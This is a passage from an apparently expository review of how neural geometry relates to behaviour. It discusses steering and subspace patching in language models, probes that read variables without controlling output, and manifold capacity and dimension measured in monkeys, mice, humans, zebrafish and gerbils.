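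On the same four tasks, this method reliably reached the target answer. Its paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the baselines' paths did for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but did worse for letters and ages. Success on this score is partly built in, because the encoder learned from distances between outputs, which the score also measures.

The weekday result still complicates the earlier study's interpretation. If a different path gives more natural outputs than the ring through the centroids, that ring is not the only geometry that controls the answer, and may not be the best description of it. Oozeer and colleagues had a few hundred distinct facts per task, each in about 21 wordings. They claim only that their curves are a useful low-dimensional approximation for steering, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

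### Beliefs, hours and character counts

Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that a model has to estimate. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and looked at its probabilities for the next number. The model's activations traced one curve as the mean of the distribution changed and another as the standard deviation changed.

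Steering along a straight line between two means also widened the model's predictions, while steering along the curve changed the mean and left the width roughly constant over some range. The straight line may widen predictions by mixing the two it connects. Suppose the model predicts numbers with a mean of 300 in one context and 700 in another, with a standard deviation of 50 in both. If a halfway activation produced an equal mixture of the two predictions, the mean would be 500 but the standard deviation would be 206, whereas an unsteered prediction with a mean of 500 would have a standard deviation of 50.

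Being able to steer either the mean or the standard deviation does not show that they are separate parts of the representation. Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the sheet for all combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the two curves. Their results cover only numerical sequences, where a continuous scale is easy to define.

A curve that fits one variable may be irrelevant to a closely related one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether position on the weekday ring also affects the time of day that a model predicts. Steering along the ring had almost no effect on the predicted hour. The researchers then took the difference between activity for late and early times, and steered along the part of it that lies off the ring, which moved the prediction by one to two hours. They also compared both edits with a random direction, and matched the two edits in size, so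 the ring's weak effect was not due to a smaller edit.

Character counting allows a different test, in which researchers train a model towards the expected shape. The Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text, which it represents along a smooth curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a model by training a small set of added weights. One version learned to put line breaks in the right place, and the other learned to arrange its activity for different counts along an ideal helix.

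| Version | Fit to the helix, $R^2$ | Line-break error, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | – |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training towards the helix improved line breaks over the original model, which sometimes broke a line 40 to 100 characters early. So the shape is relevant to the task. But the model with the much better helix made larger errors than the one trained on the task, so a researcher who chose between them by helix fit would pick the less accurate one.

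The benefit also extended beyond the few dimensions that a helix occupies. When the researchers patched the changes in layer 5 activity into the model, starting with the most important directions, even 1,024 directions recovered only about 68 per cent of the improvement. The helix also described a limited range of counts. Its fit was 0.93 for counts from 20 to 150, but fell to 0.34 when the range extended to 300.

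### Readable variables that fail to steer

A linear probe can recover a variable that has little effect on the output. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for such a case using the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have settled.

Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled, and recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B at layer 18. They subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples, including a set that another language model wrote. By the standards of probing, the model therefore represents whether a loss is settled.

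They next asked the model to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The model wagered about 84 francs more for each standard deviation increase in the signal along the direction. After controlling for prompt features such as subject and amount of money, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the signal and the change in the wager was only 0.07.

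Steering led to the same conclusion. Pushing the activity towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing it the opposite way also raised the average wager, by 12 francs. The median change was zero every time. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

This is good evidence that the direction does not control wagers when added at that layer and at the last token, but weaker evidence that the model ignores whether a loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model to label each outcome as settled or open, a task where steering along the same kind of direction should have had an obvious effect. The share labelled "settled" rose only from 14 to 20 per cent, and accuracy stayed near chance. A method that barely changes this direct judgement might miss an effect on wagers. Steering also made many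 answers unusable. At one strength, the model did not follow the instruction to give exactly two numbers for 106 of the 216 prompts from one source.

In other cases a readable variable does affect the output, but in the opposite way from what a researcher expects. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies sentences such as "At the party, Laura and Kevin were chatting, and Kevin passed a drink to", where the right continuation is "Laura". Early in training, Pythia 160M, a small language model, usually picks the repeated name, "Kevin", and is right only 31.7 per cent of the time when the options are limited to the two names.

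One explanation is that the model detects the repetition and wrongly promotes the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before, and subtracted it from the activity at the second mention. If this explanation were right, accuracy should have risen, but it fell to 29.7 per cent when they subtracted half the direction and to 23.0 per cent when they subtracted four times the direction.

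Three controls left accuracy roughly unchanged: random directions, a random direction perpendicular to the decoded one, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels. The drop in accuracy was therefore specific to the decoded direction, which seems to have been helping the model. However, the decoded direction was fitted and tested on the same prompts, so the result needs repeating on new ones. It also comes from a single early checkpoint.

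### How many directions are enough

Interventions can come closer to validating a dimension when the claim is about a subspace. If a researcher claims that a model solves a task with 100 directions, she can delete all the other directions and test whether the model still solves it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reverse dictionary task in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave models several descriptions with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and checked whether the models answered "moon". Llama 3.1 70B was right 88 per cent of the time with 24 examples.

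They searched for a subspace that the middle and late layers share, using a version of CCA for more than two sets of data. They chose its dimension with a permutation test, which keeps only the shared structure that exceeds what shuffled data would produce. This step is statistical and provides no evidence about the output.

To test the subspace, they corrupted part of the prompt and then restored the original activity inside the subspace only:

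$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupt}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}}),$$

where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. If the clean activity is $(5,2)$, the corrupted activity is $(1,4)$ and the subspace is the first axis, the patched activity is $(5,4)$. The score is the share of the lost log-probability that the patch recovers. If corruption lowers the probability of "moon" from 0.8 to 0.1 and the patch raises it to 0.6, the score is 86 per cent.

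Patching in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B recovered up to 91 per cent with corrupted example descriptions, 88 per cent with corrupted example words, and 98 per cent with a corrupted new description. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly normal performance in most layers. Deleting it cut the probability of the right word by more than 60 per cent at the most sensitive layers, but the model could often still reach the answer by other routes. Deletion had less effect when the prompt contained more examples.

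They also tested whether the arrangement of concepts inside the subspace matters. They took the difference between the activity for two concepts in one prompt, rotated it to fit the subspace of another prompt, and added it there. The output shifted from one concept to the other almost as strongly as when they patched within a single prompt. A rotation preserves distances and angles, and the tested concepts had not been used to fit it, so this result links the geometry to behaviour more directly than an RSA score could.

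Xu and colleagues compared their results with those from random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, which had much smaller effects. This control is weaker than it seems, because their method favours directions with high variance. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, a random subspace of 100 dimensions contains on average 1.2 per cent of the variance, so patching it changes very little. Random subspaces with the same share of the variance would be a fairer comparison.

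The tests also set an upper limit on the dimension rather than an exact value. If 100 directions are enough, 60 might be too, although Xu and colleagues did try other dimensions to check their choice. The limit applies to the number of linear directions, which can be larger than the intrinsic dimension. For example, the weekday ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a researcher must keep at least two directions to preserve it.

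### Edits that mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even when the network does not normally use that subspace. The patch may activate a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that the network does not normally use for that feature.

A layer with two neurons illustrates this. The first neuron's activation is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it never affects the output. The second neuron has an outgoing weight of 1, but its activation is 0 for both animals. The layer's activation pattern is therefore $(1,0)$ for a cat and $(-1,0)$ for a dog, and the layer adds nothing to the output in either case.

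Now the researcher patches the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a cat into a dog. The difference between the two patterns is $(2,0)$, and its projection onto the diagonal is $(1,1)$. The patched pattern is

$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1),$$

and the output rises by 1. The patch seems to show that the diagonal carries information about cats to the output. In fact the first neuron supplied the information, which the network ignores, and the second supplied the effect, although it never responds to animals.

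The subspace patch changes the output, but patching the whole layer, which gives $(1,0)$, does not. Patching either neuron alone also leaves the output unchanged. It is suspicious when patching part of a layer has a larger effect than patching all of it. Makelov and colleagues argue that a change in the output is not enough to show that the network uses the patched subspace, but they do not reject subspace patching.

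The pattern $(0,1)$ never occurs in normal operation, so the later layers' response to it may reveal little about how they handle ordinary inputs. Steering with large strengths or along the straight path through the middle of the weekday ring can cause the same problem. Keeping edits close to recorded activity reduces this risk, which is a good reason to steer along a fitted curve, even an approximate one. Some risk remains because an edited pattern can look natural at one layer and still conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the prompt.

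Random replacements help to separate the effect of a patch's content from the effect of disrupting the original activity. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activity at the second mention of the repeated name with activity from a prompt where another name appeared there. This raised the early model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in log-probability, by 0.95. Inserting random activity of the same size raised it by 0.92, so nearly all of the effect came from disrupting the original activity.

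To identify a cause, they replaced the outputs of 21 attention heads (the components that move information between words) with averages from prompts without a repeated name. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing these heads improved the preference by 1.09. They also tested 200 other sets of heads, matched for attention to the names and strength of effect on the repeated name. None of these improved the preference by more than 0.06. In a second model of the same size, the chosen heads improved it by 0.319, but one of the matched sets reached 0.316. A comparison with random heads would have been much easier to pass and might have hidden how weak the evidence is in that model.

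## Recordings from brains, compared with behaviour

Experimenters can overwrite any activity in an artificial network but can seldom do so in a brain, so most evidence about brains comes from comparing recordings with behaviour. For example, a study may compare activity during correct and wrong answers, or between animals that learn quickly and those that learn slowly. Some studies record no relevant behaviour and test only what a decoder can read from the activity, as the macaque test of Wakhloo and colleagues' formula did.

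### Dimension on error trials

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that the dimension of activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex fell when the monkeys made mistakes. Two monkeys saw two objects one after the other and, after a delay, were tested on their memory of the sequence. In the recognition task they released a bar when the same sequence appeared again, and in the recall task they looked at the two objects in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, which made 12 possible sequences and 24 conditions across the two tasks.

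Noise makes dimension hard to estimate directly, so Rigotti and colleagues inferred it from what linear decoders could do. With $c$ conditions, there are $2^c$ ways to label each condition 0 or 1. For a given labelling, they trained a decoder to give the right label on every trial of each condition, then tested it on new trials. If $N_c$ is the estimated number of labellings that work, the dimension is

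$$d = \log_2 N_c.$$

Suppose the four corners of the square are the responses to four conditions. A linear readout with a threshold can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, all except the same-sign label and its opposite, so $d$ is 3.8. If a third neuron signals whether the first two agree, the readout can produce all 16 and $d$ is 4. The participation ratio is 2 without the third neuron and 3 with it, so $d$ is yet another quantity called dimension. $d$ can't exceed the number of conditions, however many neurons there are.

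Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 neurons in prefrontal cortex and simulated larger populations by swapping the object labels in the recorded data. During the delay after the second object, the estimated dimension approached the maximum of 24, which corresponds to nearly 17 million labellings. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave a dimension below 8, or fewer than 256 labellings. The dimension was higher for the real neurons because many of them responded to particular combinations, such as one object shown first in one of the two tasks.

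These results concern only decoders. To relate dimension to behaviour, Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and wrong trials in the recall task, where the monkeys made enough errors for the comparison. Dimension was lower on the wrong trials.

The estimated dimension could be lower on error trials for other reasons. A labelling counts only if the decoder succeeds on new trials, so noisier activity reduces the estimate even if the average responses stay the same. Weaker responses or fewer trials would have the same effect. Rigotti and colleagues found that, for the 121 neurons with enough error trials, the numbers of correct and wrong trials differed by less than 4 per cent, and that changes in firing rate, in the variability of single neurons or in the share of active neurons did not explain the drop. A decoder could still identify the objects on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply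 forgotten them.

A lapse of attention could still reduce the dimension and separately cause the mistake. This is hard to rule out because dimension is a property of a set of trials, so researchers can't check whether low dimension on a single trial goes with a mistake on that trial.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* tested a more specific quantity in mice, the information that neurons carry about the combination of two cues. As with the same-sign label, neither cue alone determined the rewarded direction. In retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each neuron carried 86 per cent less information about the combination when the mouse turned the wrong way after the same cues. The mice finished correct and wrong trials with similar timing, which makes a general lapse of attention less likely. But the mouse turns the other way on an error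 trial, so an analysis must also separate activity that guides the turn from activity that merely reflects it.

### Inference in the human hippocampus

More dimensions can also make a task harder. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients learning which response went with each of several images. Sometimes the right responses changed for all the images without warning. A patient who noticed the change for one image could infer that the others had changed too.

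This inference is easier if neural activity represents the current set of rules, or *context*, in the same way for every image. One can test for this by training a decoder to identify the context from activity for some images, then testing it on others. Suppose two contexts and two images produce the square, with the first neuron encoding context and the second encoding the image. A decoder trained on the first image uses the first neuron, so it works perfectly on the second image.

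Adding the third neuron from the earlier example makes every labelling possible but prevents the decoder from generalising across images. The four patterns are then $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. For the first image, the two contexts differ by $(2,0,2)$, so the decoder adds the responses of the first and third neurons. For the second image, that sum is 0 in both contexts, so the decoder can only guess. The two studies don't conflict, because the monkeys had to remember particular combinations, while the patients had to carry over what they learned from one image to the others.

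Courellis and colleagues found that, of the areas they recorded, only the hippocampus represented several task variables at once in a generalisable form, and only after patients had learned to make the inference. The geometry was similar whether patients learned by trial and error or from verbal instructions. These results link geometry to behaviour because the comparison depends on whether patients could make the inference.

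A correlation between geometry and inference doesn't show that the geometry produced the inference, since patients who had worked out the rule may also have been more engaged. Stronger responses are another possible explanation, because they can make every decoder more accurate, including one tested on new images. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* reports that the hippocampal signal in brain scans was larger for correct than for incorrect inferences, and that firing in the mouse hippocampus also differed between them. A useful control compares sessions where decoders identify the context equally well when trained and tested on the same images. If decoders still generalise better to new images when patients make the inference, the arrangement of the patterns must differ and not just their strength.

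### Manifold capacity in zebrafish

Two studies of learning measured manifold capacity, which has a mathematical link to linear readouts, and also recorded the animals' behaviour.

Hu, Temiz and colleagues (2026), in *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, trained zebrafish to expect food after one odour but not after another. They scored each fish's response to an odour from its behaviour before any food arrived, using features such as swimming speed and position in the tank. After training, they detached the head, exposed part of the brain and kept the tissue alive in a chamber of flowing fluid. They recorded activity in pDp, the fish equivalent of the mammalian olfactory cortex, while odours flowed over the nose. They analysed the recordings with GLUE, the version of capacity theory that allows for correlations between manifolds.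 Each odour's manifold contained the activity patterns from the 7 seconds after the neural response began, pooled over three presentations.

Capacity was higher in 25 trained juvenile fish than in 6 untrained ones. The trained fish's manifolds had smaller radii and dimensions, and their centres were less correlated, all of which raise capacity. Their directions of variation were also less aligned, which lowers capacity, but the other differences outweighed this.

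Capacity rose modestly, by 9.6 per cent for pairs of amino acids, the class that included the trained odours, and by 5.6 per cent for pairs of bile acids, which were not used in training. Untrained fish had also had less exposure to odours, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of learning about food from the effect of exposure.

The comparison between individual fish is more informative about behaviour. Fish with higher capacity distinguished the rewarded odour from the unrewarded one more clearly in their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.56 ($P = 0.004$). The only other measure that correlated significantly with behaviour was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far one odour's patterns lie from the centre of another's, relative to the second odour's spread in that direction. The correlation was 0.42 ($P = 0.04$) for the distance from the rewarded to the unrewarded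 odour, but was not significant for the opposite direction. The accuracy of a linear decoder correlated positively with behaviour, but not significantly.

Hu and colleagues tried about seven measures, and correcting for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. Capacity still passes, but the Mahalanobis distance doesn't. This isn't enough to show that capacity predicts behaviour better than the alternatives, because with 25 fish, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A much simpler measure, the correlation between the two odours' activity patterns, correlated with behaviour at −0.38 ($P = 0.06$), narrowly missing even the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

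The fish also came from three groups trained on different odour pairs. If one pair was easier to distinguish, fish in that group could have higher capacity and perform better, even if capacity was unrelated to performance within each group. Hu and colleagues claim a link between capacity and behaviour only for juveniles, although training also raised capacity in adults.

### Gerbils that learn by listening

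In *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning*, Paraouty, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured capacity before gerbils did the task themselves. The task was to approach a food tray when a noise fluctuated 12 times a second and stay away when it fluctuated 4 times a second. Before practising, six gerbils spent five daily sessions behind an opaque divider, listening to a trained gerbil do the task. Another five heard the same sounds, with food deliveries and time-outs, but with no other gerbil present.

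The researchers scored performance by

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A gerbil that responds to 80 per cent of food signals and 25 per cent of the others has a $d'$ of about 1.5, which was the criterion for having learned the task. Gerbils that had listened to another gerbil reached it after 5.0 days of practice on average, and the others after 9.6.

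During the five sessions of listening, capacity in the auditory cortex rose in the first group but not in the second. The manifold radius shrank, while the dimension didn't change. The researchers also trained a linear decoder on the activity and calculated its $d'$. The table shows the $P$ values for the correlations between these measures and the gerbils' behavioural $d'$ in practice.

| Measure of auditory cortex activity | Measured before practice | Measured during practice |
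|---|---|---|
| Decoder's $d'$ | 0.002 | less than 0.0001 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Manifold radius | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Manifold dimension | 0.43 | 0.007 |

Capacity was related to the animals' later behaviour, but an ordinary decoder's score was related to it at least as strongly. The geometric analysis helps to explain how the activity became easier to decode, by linking the change to a fall in radius. The result for dimension depends on when it is measured.

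These correlations combine the two groups, and the gerbils that had listened to another gerbil had higher capacity and learned faster, so the difference between the groups could produce the correlations. Paraouty and colleagues report results for each group separately for a related measure, how much the typical single neuron improved at distinguishing the sounds. This improvement predicted the number of practice days in the first group ($P = 0.02$) but not in the second ($P = 0.14$), though the groups had only six and four animals.

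In another experiment, gerbils received muscimol, a drug that silenced their auditory cortex, before each listening session. They took 9.4 days to learn, compared with 5.2 for gerbils that received salt water. This is causal evidence that the auditory cortex contributes to this kind of learning, but not causal evidence about capacity, because the drug suppressed the activity as a whole instead of rearranging it.

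### People's similarity judgements

In people, similarity judgements are a more direct test of geometry. Participants rate how alike pairs of objects are, or pick the odd one out of three. Researchers turn these judgements into a table of dissimilarities, which they can correlate with a table computed from brain activity or from a network, as in RSA.

Neither table is perfectly reliable, and this limits how well they can agree. If repeating the measurements would give tables that correlate with the originals at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the highest correlation one can expect between the two tables is about

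$$\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}.$$

If the reliability is 0.25 for the brain data and 0.81 for the ratings, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.45. An observed correlation of 0.30 is then two thirds of the ceiling, although it looks weak on its own.

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the odd-one-out test to image networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), using human judgements of 1,854 everyday objects. Of each three objects, the network's choice was the one outside the pair with the most similar representations. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and because those choices vary, the highest achievable score is about 67 per cent. The networks scored below this. Their size and architecture made almost no difference to the score, but their training data and objective mattered much more.

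Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation of the networks' representations to one set of human judgements, which substantially improved agreement with two other sets. The networks therefore already contained much of the information that people used, but weighted it differently. The square and the rectangle differ in this way, and comparing unadjusted distances can't distinguish missing information from information with too little variance.

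Judging similarity is also an unusual behaviour because people can choose which features to compare. Asked to pick the odd one out from a lemon, a canary and an orange, someone might choose the orange because it isn't yellow, or the canary because it isn't a fruit. No single table of distances can explain both answers. A brain area that matches the ratings may be responding to other features that correlate with the ones people judge, as Dujmović and colleagues' pixel-reading networks did.

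### Networks as models of the visual brain

Many researchers evaluate networks by how well they predict recorded brain activity. They show the same images or stories to people and to a network, then fit a linear regression from a layer's activity to the response at each recording site. The layer's *encoding performance* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new images or stories.

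Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that image networks with higher dimension better predicted activity in visual cortex, in both monkeys and people (*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, 2024). They measured dimension with a linear method based on variance. The higher-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories, which fits the few-shot theory described earlier.

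A later, broader analysis supports that connection. *Model manifold analysis suggests the human visual brain is less like an optimal classifier* (2025) computed 12 geometric measures for 117 image networks and tested which best predicted a network's fit to brain scans of people looking at photographs. The scans covered the occipitotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. The signal-to-noise ratio from few-shot learning predicted this fit better than either manifold capacity or the network's accuracy at recognising objects. This held across different sets of images, and when the comparison was limited to networks with different architectures trained on the same data.

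Extra directions within a category lower capacity but can raise this ratio. The paper concludes that this part of the brain supplies a set of features for recognising objects, and that recognition itself happens elsewhere. This is plausible, but it rests on which networks resemble the brain scans. The conclusion would be stronger if the same measure, calculated from brain activity, predicted how quickly people learn new categories.

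### Dimension and the brain's response to language

For language, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) compared the layers within each of six language models and three speech models in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. The brain recordings came from three people who listened to about 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and nine who listened to a 30-minute podcast with electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG).

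The middle layers predicted the brain best, and these were also the layers where the intrinsic dimension peaked. Across all layers of all nine models, the rank correlation between dimension and encoding performance was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG. Within single models it was usually higher, but it was not significant in two of the nine for fMRI and one for ECoG. (The dimension estimates came from Gride, so the doubts about whether such peaks reflect true dimension apply here too.)

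Cheng and colleagues used this to test a popular explanation, that language models resemble the brain because both predict the next word. If so, the layers best at predicting the next word should also best predict brain activity. But next-word prediction improved up to the last layer, while encoding performance peaked 40 to 70 per cent of the way through the model. In a regression on the fMRI data that included both dimension and next-word error, only dimension mattered.

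Any two quantities that peak in the middle of a network will correlate across its layers. The researchers therefore followed one model, Pythia 6.9B, through training. The layer with the highest dimension changed before settling at layer 13, where the fit to fMRI also peaked, so the match isn't just a fixed effect of depth. Still, many properties of a model develop together during training.

Two further experiments examined the direction of causation. In the first, fine-tuning a speech model to predict brain scans raised its intrinsic dimension and also made information about meaning easier to read from its activity. The second experiment gave each word random features and raised their dimension directly. Encoding performance levelled off at about 0.04 even when the dimension exceeded 150, whereas layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension.

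High dimension alone is therefore not enough for a layer to predict the brain well. Cheng and colleagues describe high dimension as a symptom of learning rich features of language, but they also call it "necessary", which these experiments don't establish. Testing whether it is necessary would require lowering the dimension of a layer that predicts the brain well while keeping its information about meaning.

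### Predicting the brain is not predicting behaviour

None of these encoding results shows that dimension affects what people do. In the language study, participants only listened. A measure could predict activity in an area perfectly even if that activity had no effect on their understanding, as with the spillover activity in Pohl and colleagues' example.

The regression also discards information about how a network behaves, because it fits new weights for every recording site instead of using the network's own readout. The earlier pair of networks with identical hidden layers and unrelated outputs would therefore have the same encoding performance. In the study of 117 networks, recognition accuracy predicted brain fit less well than a geometric measure did, so even in practice a better fit to the brain needn't mean better performance.

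A correlation of 0.1 between predicted and actual responses accounts for 1 per cent of the variance. Some of the remainder is noise that no model could predict, and the average correlation includes sites that have little to do with language. But the model could still miss a lot of activity that matters to behaviour.

To connect networks, brain activity and behaviour, researchers could record brain activity while people make errors, and test whether the part of the activity that a network predicts also predicts those errors. If the network predicts only the part that is the same on correct and wrong trials, its encoding performance may be high yet irrelevant to the choice.

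### Few neurons and few trials

Juvenile zebrafish are an unusually favourable case because Hu and colleagues could record about 1,400 neurons per fish, covering most of the area they were studying. The theory behind manifold capacity assumes a large population recorded together, but Paraouty and colleagues recorded the 396 well-isolated neurons in their first group of gerbils from six animals over many days. An fMRI measurement averages over many neurons, which can hide differences between them.

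Researchers often enlarge a small sample by combining neurons from different sessions, as Rigotti and colleagues did. This discards any noise that the neurons share. Suppose each of $n$ neurons distinguishes two conditions with a discriminability of $d'_1$, and the noise in every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. If all the neurons respond more strongly to the same condition, the best linear readout of the population achieves

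$$d' = d'_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

For 100 neurons with a $d'_1$ of 0.3, this gives 3.0 if their noise is independent and 0.9 if the correlation is 0.1. An unbiased decoder would choose correctly about 93 per cent of the time with independent noise and 68 per cent with correlated noise. Combining sessions can therefore make a population look much more reliable than it is. In other arrangements, shared noise reduces accuracy less or even improves it. Rigotti and colleagues report that ignoring it had little effect on their decoders.

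Noise is a particular problem for comparisons with behaviour because animals are usually trained until they make few mistakes. Error trials matter most for these comparisons but provide the least data. An estimate of dimension from 20 error trials will usually differ from one based on 200 correct trials, even if the activity is the same. Using the same number of trials for both solves this but discards most of the recording.

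### Why causal tests of geometry are rare

Silencing an area, as in the gerbils, changes every aspect of its activity at once. Hu and colleagues also made a more precise intervention, using light to switch off the input to pDp during an odour response. Activity there decayed within about a tenth of a second, which suggests that pDp does not sustain a stable pattern by itself. The experiment tested how the activity is sustained, but not whether its geometry affects the fish's choices.

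A causal test would have to move the activity pattern for one odour closer to that for another, keep total activity the same, and check whether the fish confuses the two odours more often. Experimenters can stimulate chosen neurons with light, but they would need to do so while the fish makes its choice, and in enough neurons to shift the population's activity pattern. They would also need controls like those for artificial networks, such as an equally large shift that leaves the distance between the two odours' patterns unchanged. Without such controls, they couldn't tell whether the fish made more mistakes because the patterns were closer or because the stimulation disrupted its normal activity.
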